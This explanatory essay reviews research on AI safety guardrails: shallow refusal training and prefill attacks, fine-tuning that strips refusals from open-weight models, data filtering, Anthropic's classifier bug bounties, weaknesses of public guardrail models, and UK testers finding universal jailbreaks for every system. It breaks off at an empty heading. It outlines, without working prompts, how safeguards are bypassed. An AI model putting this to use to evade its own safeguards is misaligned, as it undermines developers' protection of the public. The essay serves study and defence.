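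Ordinary tests miss this because training can make harmful answers rare just by changing how answers begin. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability that the model starts one multiplied by the probability that it then carries on. Suppose, with invented figures, that a base model starts a harmful answer 70% of the time and finishes 90% of those it starts, for a total of 63%. If training cuts the 70% to 1% and leaves the 90% unchanged, the total falls to 0.9%. The model looks safe, but it is still as likely to finish a harmful answer once it has started one. Qi and colleagues also tested whether the safety-trained Llama would recover from a bad start. It produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and in 57.0% when there were forty.

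"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" attributes models' failure to refuse after a harmful opening to their training data. People who write sample answers wouldn't naturally start explaining how to break into a house and then refuse halfway through, so the data lacks examples of this. Reinforcement learning doesn't fill the gap, because it scores only what the model itself writes. Once the model opens nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings from which it could learn to recover.

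To fix this, they wrote 256 of the unnatural examples, in which a reply starts harmfully, breaks off and becomes a refusal. In half of the training draws the refusal came immediately, and in the other half it followed 1 to 100 harmful tokens. They mixed these with harmless requests, paired with the original model's own answers, to keep the model useful. After this training, the model produced harmful content in only 2.8% of cases when its reply began with five harmful tokens, and in 4.5% when it began with forty. On the same instructions, the success rates of two other kinds of attack fell from 36.5% to 18.4% and from 54.9% to 11.3%. The model became only slightly less useful, with judges preferring its answers to a reference model's 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the original model.

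That is a large improvement for 256 examples, although 18.4% is still a high failure rate. The models were also small ones from 2023 and 2024, and the repaired Llama remained vulnerable to people who deliberately retrained it on harmful data.

### What later work has changed

The diagnosis has held up fairly well. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, though it relies on the 2024 finding and includes no new survey of the largest commercial systems. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a more general explanation. A model that writes one token at a time learns above all to stay consistent with what it has already written, and refusing partway through a helpful answer breaks that consistency. If this is right, the opening of the answer is just the most obvious weak point, and training has to teach the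 model to recover at any point in the answer.

Encouragingly, models seem to recognize harm in their own answers. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal activity separates harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer gets longer. The signal is clearest when the researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and developers can use this signal to trigger a late refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites related work in which models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. Models therefore mainly lack the connection between the two, which is probably easier to train than recognition from scratch.

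Some training methods already reach deeper into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduces safety training in stages and measures, at each position, how much less likely the trained model makes each token of a harmful answer. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 9.0 with staged training, compared with 3.3 under the baseline training. These figures are differences in log probability. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, staged training made the typical harmful token about 8,000 times less likely than in the untrained model, and the baseline made it about 27 times less likely. Even the baseline therefore suppressed harmful tokens well beyond the opening, so "a few tokens deep" describes where most of the effect lies rather than a hard boundary.

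*ShallowDefend* instead trains its model to write an assessment of the conversation, then commit to a decision, and then reply. The effect of training spreads over the whole assessment and peaks around the decision. The safety of the reply therefore no longer depends on the first few words, but it still depends heavily on the decision.

All of this helps against users who can only send prompts, but much less against someone who has the weights, because refusal also depends on a small part of the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* reports that about 5% of a model's neurons account for more than 90% of the causal effect on its safety behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes safety training as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact. Further training can remove an open-weight model's refusals without removing its abilities.

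### Training models to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make refusals survive such changes, for example by simulating the tampering during safety training. According to a review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), developers often report that these defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Independent testers, however, have found that the best defences last for several hundred steps.

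Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences, against nine kinds of tampering under the same conditions. They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They counted only tampering that did not lower the model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning by more than 10%, because careless tampering can make a model comply with everything while destroying most of its knowledge. Without this limit, one model's accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

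All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. The best defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model with that defence got only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended version. Most of the drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none of the defences withstood full-strength tampering. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, did no better in a smaller trial.

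The defences did help against much milder tampering. In the best case, careful tuning cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Even limited protection is useful, since honest users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Qi and colleagues found that training Llama to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they limited how much that training could change the model's predictions for the first five tokens of its answers, the rate was 3.2% and the summaries were nearly as good. A company that retrains models for its customers can impose this limit, but the publisher of an open-weight model can only recommend it.

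### Leaving the knowledge out

Retraining a model cannot recover knowledge it never learned. *Deep Ignorance*, the experiment with filtered biology text, is the main public test of this idea. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered the training documents in two stages. First, a program searched them for words from a list that another model had compiled from 24,453 specialist documents. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these words to need further checking. A small classifier then screened the rest to determine which to discard. The classifier added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

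The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list had flagged, about 8% to 9% of the total. The researchers tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on sensitive but harmless biology. They had to remove some questions first, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. On the version of the test that kept models from comparing the options, the filtered models did no better than chance.

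These models withstood 10,000 steps of hostile training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had survived. Ordinary retraining on encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot. Their own runs took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone who can manage a hundred steps can probably manage thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting suitable text. The harmless dataset they used, along with its test questions, cost its makers over $200,000, and a dangerous equivalent would require rare expertise. The protection is therefore strongest where such text is scarce.

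*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) fits this explanation. It studies models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose, and finds that retraining can reverse the filtering relatively easily. All the sequences came from public sources. If an attacker can download the missing data for free, filtering mostly just delays them.

Filtering has other limits. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool, although a person with the right document and some training may not need the model. A further safeguard added after training made the models less able to use such information, but no combination of defences withstood the strongest attack in the study. Filtering can also backfire when it targets unwanted behaviours. Other researchers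 who removed toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise knowledge depends on a few documents, while a tendency to be rude or compliant can be learned from almost any text. Besides filtering, they tried teaching the models false biology, which gave no clear benefit.

Newer methods try to improve on filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered text and periodically adjusted its weights to make it worse at predicting medical research papers, which stood in for dangerous material. Restoring the medical knowledge took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did with filtering alone. Stronger suppression did some damage to the knowledge they wanted to keep, but the trade-off improved as models grew. The 20-fold figure comes from a model with 1 billion parameters, so it is not yet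 clear how well the method works on a large one.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) confines knowledge of sensitive subjects such as virology to separate modules in the network. A developer can then train one model and switch modules off for some users. With data filtering, Anthropic explains, the developer would have to train two models to give a vetted laboratory one version and everyone else another. In tests on models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, a model with a module switched off behaved much like one that had never seen the data. It also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge better than models that had learned it and then been put through "unlearning". A developer could presumably delete the modules before publishing the weights. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, calls it preliminary in its post on the paper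 and has not used the method in its production models.

It is hard to know how much of this filtering companies already do. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biosecurity text from the training data of its 2025 open-weight model. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the large laboratories could certainly afford to filter their data, "and who knows if they do it."

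### How far open models trail

The weakness of these safeguards matters more as open-weight models become more capable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. The lag in hacking ability is somewhat longer. Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

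These comparisons cover public models, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones in-house. Still, they suggest that when a closed model acquires a dangerous ability, its safeguards keep that ability from most people for about half a year, until a model without those safeguards can do the same. The institute warned that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare, The Decoder reported.

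### The dispute over open release

This became a public dispute in July 2026. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, performed nearly as well as the best American systems, and some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using such models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and many others signed a letter against restrictions. Anthropic was the only leading laboratory to decline to sign it.

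Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that altered copies are hard to trace. But its signatories argue that closed models are not inherently safe, because attackers can breach or misuse them and outsiders can't see when they fail. They also want defenders to have models as capable as those attackers use. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute argues, as reported in *Media Monitor* (2026), that open models keep power from concentrating in a few hands.

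Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in *Our position on open-weights models* that he had never sought a ban. He wrote that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop attackers, since few attackers are legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and tighter controls on chips for China. He doubts that openness favours defenders, especially in biology, where a capable model might help somebody make a pandemic virus quickly while a defence takes years. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest, as do the signatories who sell chips and hosting for open ones.

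The signatories are right that safeguards on closed services are brittle, but a company can repair a closed model on the day it learns of a jailbreak, whereas it cannot repair a copy of an open model on a stranger's computer. How much open models help defenders probably depends on the threat. A security team can use a model to find a software flaw and fix it the same afternoon, but vaccinating a country takes much longer. *AI safety is not a model property* proposes putting defences where attackers use a model's output, such as email filters that catch phishing regardless of who or what wrote it. Such defences work equally well against open and closed models, provided there is somewhere to put them.

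An American restriction on publishing would also leave most of the capable open-weight models available, since most are Chinese, as Hedlin notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026). Hedlin would rather have the United States build safer open models. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to testing for biological weapons risks. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (2026), danielms, who works for a company that serves open models, would leave them alone and halt development at the frontier. danielms argues that only the most advanced systems could start improving themselves out of human control. That argument may hold for loss of control, but it doesn't address misuse.

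Staged release is a compromise between publishing at once and never publishing. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, releasing larger versions over about nine months while it watched for abuse. A developer today could give security teams and vaccine researchers a model months before everyone else, which would meet part of the signatories' demand. The final stage is still irreversible, so developers have to base that decision on tests made beforehand, and those tests need to include tampering. Evaluators often test only the model as the developer built it, as Hossain and colleagues point out, but a determined attacker will modify an open-weight model before using it.

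## Anthropic's safety classifiers and the case for several layers

Closed models can have safety classifiers as well as refusal training, and Anthropic's published tests of its classifiers are the strongest technical evidence that guardrails can work. The classifiers cover a narrow range of subjects, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where the possible harm is large enough to justify some false positives.

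### Training a classifier from a written list

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, begin with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what a classifier should allow and block. Their list for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and household chemicals, and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed topics are meant to limit false positives, because without them a classifier could learn to block chemistry in general.

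A language model without refusal training then writes the training examples, which include requests in every category on the list and both harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model invent further attacks. To train the classifier on plenty of harmless text as well, they add a large pool of ordinary requests from contractors. When a new danger appears, they can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

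The 2025 system has two classifiers, both language models with extra training. One checks the user's request. The other scores the answer after every token as the model writes it. If the score passes a threshold, the software stops the answer. The user has already seen the text up to that point, so the classifier has to react before the answer becomes useful.

This makes the answer check harder to train, because each training label applies to a whole answer, while the score has to be right partway through. Let the score *p* be the predicted probability that the full answer is harmful. At each token, the training algorithm minimises −log *p* if the answer is harmful and −log(1 − *p*) if it is harmless. Many harmful answers open with the same sentences as harmless ones. If half the training answers that share an opening are harmful, the algorithm pushes the score for that opening towards 0.5,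 although the opening itself contains nothing dangerous.

A single high score ends the answer, which Sharma and colleagues also had to allow for in training. They first trained the classifier on the score at each token and then gradually switched to the highest score so far. Training on the highest score from the start would have matched the real system better, but it can be unstable because the algorithm learns from only one token at a time.

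### The 2025 tests

Anthropic tested a prototype of its safety classifiers through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. The company invited 405 people, of whom 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants were told how the system was built and had to get it to answer ten forbidden questions about weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on this over two months (uncertainty range 3,242 to 7,417 hours). A language model compared each answer with one from an unguarded model and graded it by how much of the same detail it contained.

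None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of the unguarded model. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. When the graders required full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Sharma and colleagues suspect that these figures overstate the danger, because the most successful participants mostly found ways to please the grader.

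The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. Refusing that much also gave it a large advantage in a test of robustness, so the bounty showed only that strong protection was possible if the classifier also refused a large share of ordinary traffic.

The researchers later ran a sample of the participants' prompts through the model with different safeguards switched on. The attack success rate was about 16% with no safeguards, 14% with refusal training, 2% with the request check added and 0.5% with the answer check added as well. The rate without safeguards was low because participants had often changed the questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful. Refusal training contributed very little here. The request check stopped about six-sevenths of the attacks that got past refusal training, and the answer check stopped three-quarters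 of the remainder.

Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed content and recalibrated thresholds. They tested it on computer-generated jailbreaks aimed at getting information about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the paper, the attack success rate fell from 86% with refusal training alone to 4.4% with the classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refused conversations in the sample of 5,000, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

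That sample mostly reflects people who never ask about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions. When they used the same method with the prototype's broader list of weapons topics, the refusal rate was about 1.74%. How much a safeguard gets in the way therefore depends heavily on the user, and a chemistry student may run into a classifier every week that a novelist never notices.

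In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the system. In one week, 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with it and spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions on chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded with all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a technique Anthropic considered borderline universal. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

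Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone building a weapon would have to test the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have updated them or investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them. These are fair points, but a real attacker would not have been limited to a week.

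### Why universal jailbreaks matter most

Making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner may need help with nearly all of them. A jailbreak that answers only one question doesn't help with the rest. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on their most successful participant, who got detailed answers to six out of ten questions. If an attacker needs a detailed answer at every step and has a 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of completing ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. For twenty steps, it is about 0.004%.

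The calculation helps show why partial protection can be worth having, but its exact results mean little because it treats the steps as independent and equally difficult. Sharma and colleagues call it illustrative. An attacker could fill some gaps from a textbook or another company's model. Someone trained in chemistry might need help with only one step, and then a narrow jailbreak would be enough.

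### The 2026 successor

Further testing exposed weaknesses in the 2025 design. It checked answers without the request, and some answers look harmless unless read alongside the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two checks with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the request and the answer together. This was more robust but took 50% more compute, because a larger model now had to process every answer.

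To reduce the computing required, a lightweight classifier screens all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding one. A false alarm at the screening stage uses some computing time but does not lead to a refusal, so developers can set the threshold low. In the final version, a linear probe, which is a small calculation on the model's own internal activity, does the screening.

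As a model processes each token, every layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total *z* into a probability of harm, 1/(1 + e^−*z*). This adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. A probe on all its layers would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

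They made two changes to how the probe learns. They average *z* over 16 tokens, so that one odd word does not stop an answer. They also weight tokens in proportion to e^*z*, so that the highest scores count most. If an answer has scores of −4, −4 and 3, the last one gets 99.8% of the weight. The training algorithm then hardly penalises the probe for treating the opening of a harmful answer as harmless.

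On about 7,000 exchanges collected from earlier red-teaming, the probe alone had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, almost as low as the separate classifier's. However, it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. Combining the two worked better than either alone, and much better than combining two separate classifiers of different sizes. Cunningham and colleagues say this is because the probe and the separate classifier shared fewer errors than the two separate classifiers did.

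This result is more hopeful than Karne's, in which no pair of monitors beat the best single one. The results probably differ because Karne's monitors were mostly public tools, while this probe uses information that is not available from the text alone. The researchers chose the best weighting of the two scores using the same data they tested it on, which inflates the result, but equal weighting did nearly as well.

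They then paid testers to attack four versions of the system in turn. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Queries by testers | Rate per million queries | Share of ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
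|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer checks | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic's new system adds roughly 1% in extra computing for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version, according to its post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The probe sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier.

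The improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87% drop reported in Anthropic's post, which compares 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points measured in 2025. The 2025 figure came from a different version and a sample too small to distinguish it from zero. Compared with the older design in the table, which refused 0.073% of traffic, the drop is about a third. One refusal in 2,000 queries is a minor inconvenience for most users.

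The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin, because the final system's rate is based on the one vulnerability testers found. If the system had been no stronger than the older design, they would have expected to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. That calculation treats queries as independent. The four systems also protected different versions of Claude, and the questions and payments changed partway through the tests.

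Universal jailbreaks were also harder to find on the newer systems. Testers found four that got answers to all eight questions on the older design, after an average of 27 hours' work, and one on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none on the final system in about 1,736 hours. They didn't find any on the two-stage version either, but experts outside the bounty programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A bounty that ends without a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

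Attackers who get through may also receive worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a difficult science test using two jailbreaks that had worked on the older classifiers. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. This is an obstacle for beginners, who can't tell which answers are wrong. The researchers don't rely on this effect, because the large difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that somebody could find one that lowers the score less.

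### The biology classifier of August 2026

Anthropic has since used the same method on much more capable models. It launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that blocked more broadly than before, including almost every biology question. Blocked requests went to a less capable model instead of being refused. Anthropic said at the time that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average across all subjects.

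In August the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses of biology in detail, asked experts to comment on it, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork now usually reach Fable 5, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not.

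The update shows how quickly a developer can change a classifier without changing the model, but not how much the change weakened protection. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests and professional research, but it gives no attack success rate to compare with the 85%. Part of the improvement also comes from starting with a classifier that blocked nearly everything.

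### How far layers multiply

Sharma and colleagues compare their safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, an image from research on industrial accidents. Every slice has holes, but a hole in one usually lies over a solid part of the next. Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls, refusal training and later analysis of usage as layers around Fable 5.

Three layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests will together miss 0.1% if their errors are independent and 10% if they all miss the same requests.

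Even unrelated layers can make the same errors, because some requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose that a tenth of harmful requests are well disguised, and that each layer misses 82% of those and 2% of the rest, or 10% overall. Even if the layers work independently on each kind of request, all three will miss about 55% of the disguised ones. That is 5.5% of all harmful requests, or 55 times the 0.1% expected from multiplying the three overall miss rates. The requests that get through will also come mostly from the people who took the most trouble to disguise them.

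A developer therefore gains most from layers that use different evidence. A second classifier trained on the same examples tends to miss the same disguised requests. A request that gets past a text classifier may not get past a probe, which reads the model's activations, or account monitoring.

### Repeated attempts and rare harms

Even if all the layers fail together on only 0.1% of tries, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent tries, which software can make in an afternoon.

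If the company closes an account after 20 blocked requests, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 2% per account, and the attacker needs around 50 accounts to get back to 63%. In this example, the ban helps more than making the classifier ten times better would. With a 0.01% chance per try, an attacker with unlimited tries would still have a 9.5% chance of success in every thousand tries.

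Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers who learn from each failure do better over time, although simply repeating a blocked request will rarely help. In the public challenge, nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the next two, which suggests that learning matters. The hours that skilled people need to find a jailbreak are therefore a better measure than the success rate of a single attempt.

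When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests blocked by even a very accurate classifier are harmless. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest, only about one blocked request in 100 is harmful. Halving the false-positive rate to 0.05% raises this to about one in 54.

A company therefore can't treat a single blocked request as evidence of bad intent. A harmless customer who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, by the same calculation as for the attacker. If false alarms were independent, the chance of ten in 1,000 requests would be roughly one in nine million. They might be close to independent for a novelist, but not for a virologist, because nearly everything a virologist asks is close to the classifier's boundary. So a rule that bans people after ten blocks would mostly ban harmless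 users. Companies need another way to identify legitimate researchers, to whom Anthropic has promised separate access to its models' biology abilities.

### Guardrail models that anyone can download

Many businesses that build on language models have no team to train classifiers, so they use a public guardrail model. Tests of these models are much less encouraging. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten, from companies including Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones.

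Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the familiar prompts, at 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suspects that some models learned the public collections during training, but the new prompts may instead have been harder.

The two sets of prompts are not directly comparable because about 500 of the familiar prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. A model that blocks almost nothing therefore looks worse on the new set. Young's totals make it possible to separate out the harmful prompts, and on those alone Qwen3Guard still fell from about 90% to between 29% and 36%, so its drop is real. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 appears to fall by 26 points, but it missed most of the harmful prompts in both sets, catching only about a fifth of the familiar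 ones and between 19% and 27% of the new ones.

Young also found the usual trade-off, with models that let through nearly all harmless prompts tending to miss most harmful ones. Larger models were not always better than smaller ones from the same family. Two of the guardrail models answered harmful prompts instead of classifying them in 11.1% and 13.6% of their responses. A company can prevent some of the damage by never showing a guardrail model's text to users.

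The study used only 145 new prompts, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 8 points. Young wrote the prompts to find weaknesses, and all were single messages in English. Young did not test the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI use on their own services, because the companies' terms forbid it. The results are a strong reason not to choose a guardrail model by its score on a public test, but they provide little evidence about those private systems.

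A guardrail's performance also depends on the subject. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compares 19 guardrail models across eight domains and finds that each does well in some and badly in others. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail, for example, caught 79.7% of unsafe content in its best category and 27.1% in its worst. A developer who needs protection in one domain has to test the guardrail in that domain.

Harmless text can change a guardrail model's decision. Many business systems look up documents and add them to the user's question before the language model answers. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), She, Peterson and colleagues added ordinary Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful questions and compared five models' verdicts with and without the passages. Three of the models were versions of Llama Guard, and two were general OpenAI models instructed to act as guardrails.

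The models' verdicts on questions changed in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Their verdicts on answers changed in 8.4% of cases, and 64% of a hand-checked sample of 150 changes were for the worse. Adding one document was enough to cause most of the effect. Asking the models to reason for longer, or telling them to expect added documents, helped only a little.

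Cunningham and colleagues found that a classifier did better when it could see more of the conversation, whereas here extra text made the models worse. These findings can both hold if extra text helps only when it is relevant to the decision. A user's question helps to explain the answer, but an encyclopedia article on the same subject does not make a harmful question less harmful.

Newer guardrail models are designed to generalise better. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes a model trained to write the best case that a prompt is innocent and the best case that it is harmful before choosing between them. The model outperformed other public guardrail models, especially on kinds of data it had not trained on. However, writing both cases makes each check slower, and doing well on unfamiliar prompts is easier than withstanding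 an attacker who studies the model.

### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Their developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, because they had tested the defences on fixed lists of old attacks or against weak automated ones.

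Anthropic's own tests also differ in whether attackers could adapt. The fall in the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% was measured on prompts generated in advance. Some targeted classifiers and many used techniques absent from the training data, but none were revised after a refusal. The bounties and the public challenge are better evidence because people could keep changing their approach. They support the more modest conclusion that a universal jailbreak takes skilled people many hours to find.

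How much protection those hours provide depends on the attacker. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their participants represent only some of the people who might attack a model, and that larger rewards might have produced stronger attacks. The 1,736 hours spent testing the 2026 system equal roughly one year of full-time work for one person. That is more than most lone amateurs would spend, but a state-funded team of ten could match it in just over a month.

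## What British and American government testers found

Anthropic ran most of the tests of its own classifiers, but two government bodies have tested the leading models from outside. Britain's AI Security Institute works with the developers and measures how long its specialists take to defeat a system's safeguards. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, posed as ordinary customers in spring 2026 and told the developers only afterwards. Both got past every system they attacked. Getting past safeguards does not necessarily make an attacker more dangerous, and the best evidence on whether it does comes from studies of novices.

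### A universal jailbreak for every system

The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brings together two years of this work on more than 30 systems. To test safeguards, specialists at the institute pose as attackers and try to extract answers that break the developer's policies. They look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests.

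When the institute compares systems, it records how long its experts take to develop a strong universal jailbreak, meaning one that extracts forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards would give it. The accuracy requirement matters because some jailbreaks make the model's answers worse, as Cunningham and colleagues found when they tested Claude.

The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. The figure of 30 systems covers all its research, including tests of scientific knowledge and hacking, so it is not a count of jailbreaks. This finding is stronger evidence against perfect guardrails than the mathematical proofs are, because it comes from real systems. Because the testers succeeded every time, their success rate can't distinguish a weak safeguard from a strong one, and the time they took to find each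 jailbreak is more informative.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The institute's main comparison is between two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Testers tried to get both to answer requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. For the earlier model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a vulnerability that was already public. The later model required a new jailbreak and more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort. Once found, the two attacks worked about equally well.

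The UK AI Security Institute attributes this kind of progress to extra layers of protection, including better safety training, real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers, and faster fixes for universal jailbreaks. A British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports "huge strides" but acknowledges that every system tested can still be bypassed in some way.

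The 40-fold difference comes from a single pair of models, so it does not establish a rate of improvement. The seven hours also include inventing the attack, whereas the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering the published vulnerability. The comparison is therefore better evidence of protection against people who copy jailbreaks than against people who invent them.

Seven hours is only one working day. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack, but it has not measured this. Anthropic's paid testers took longer, averaging 27 hours per universal jailbreak on its older classifiers and 100 hours on the next version. These figures come from different people, systems and definitions of success. They suggest that a skilled attacker would need between a day and a few weeks to break the best safeguards, which would stop most casual users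 but not a patient, organised group.

### Where the protection is thin

Progress has been much slower outside biology and at some companies. Even among recent releases, the institute found some systems that basic, publicly available jailbreaks worked on, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. On the same model, its testers found jailbreaks for other kinds of misuse much faster than for biology. Some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Testers jailbroke open-weight models very quickly, in about the same time as the less well-defended closed models.

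Protection varies by subject for two main reasons. A company may build a monitoring model that covers only one kind of misuse and leave the rest to refusal training. Some subjects have fewer harmless uses, so a developer can block them strictly without annoying many customers. Malicious hacking requests are harder to classify because security teams and attackers both want to know where a program is weak.

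The institute found only a very weak relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. It compared each model's resistance in a public attack competition, run with Gray Swan AI, with the model's score on a standard science test. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to attack if the separate monitor that checks it does not keep up.

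According to the UK AI Security Institute, the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on how much effort and money the developer puts into it. Better models don't automatically come with better protection, so governments can't simply wait for safeguards to improve. They have to either trust companies to spend enough on protection or require them to.

The newest models in the report are from October 2025, so the exact times are probably out of date. GAO's tests came about six months later and covered two subjects other than biology.

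### GAO's covert tests

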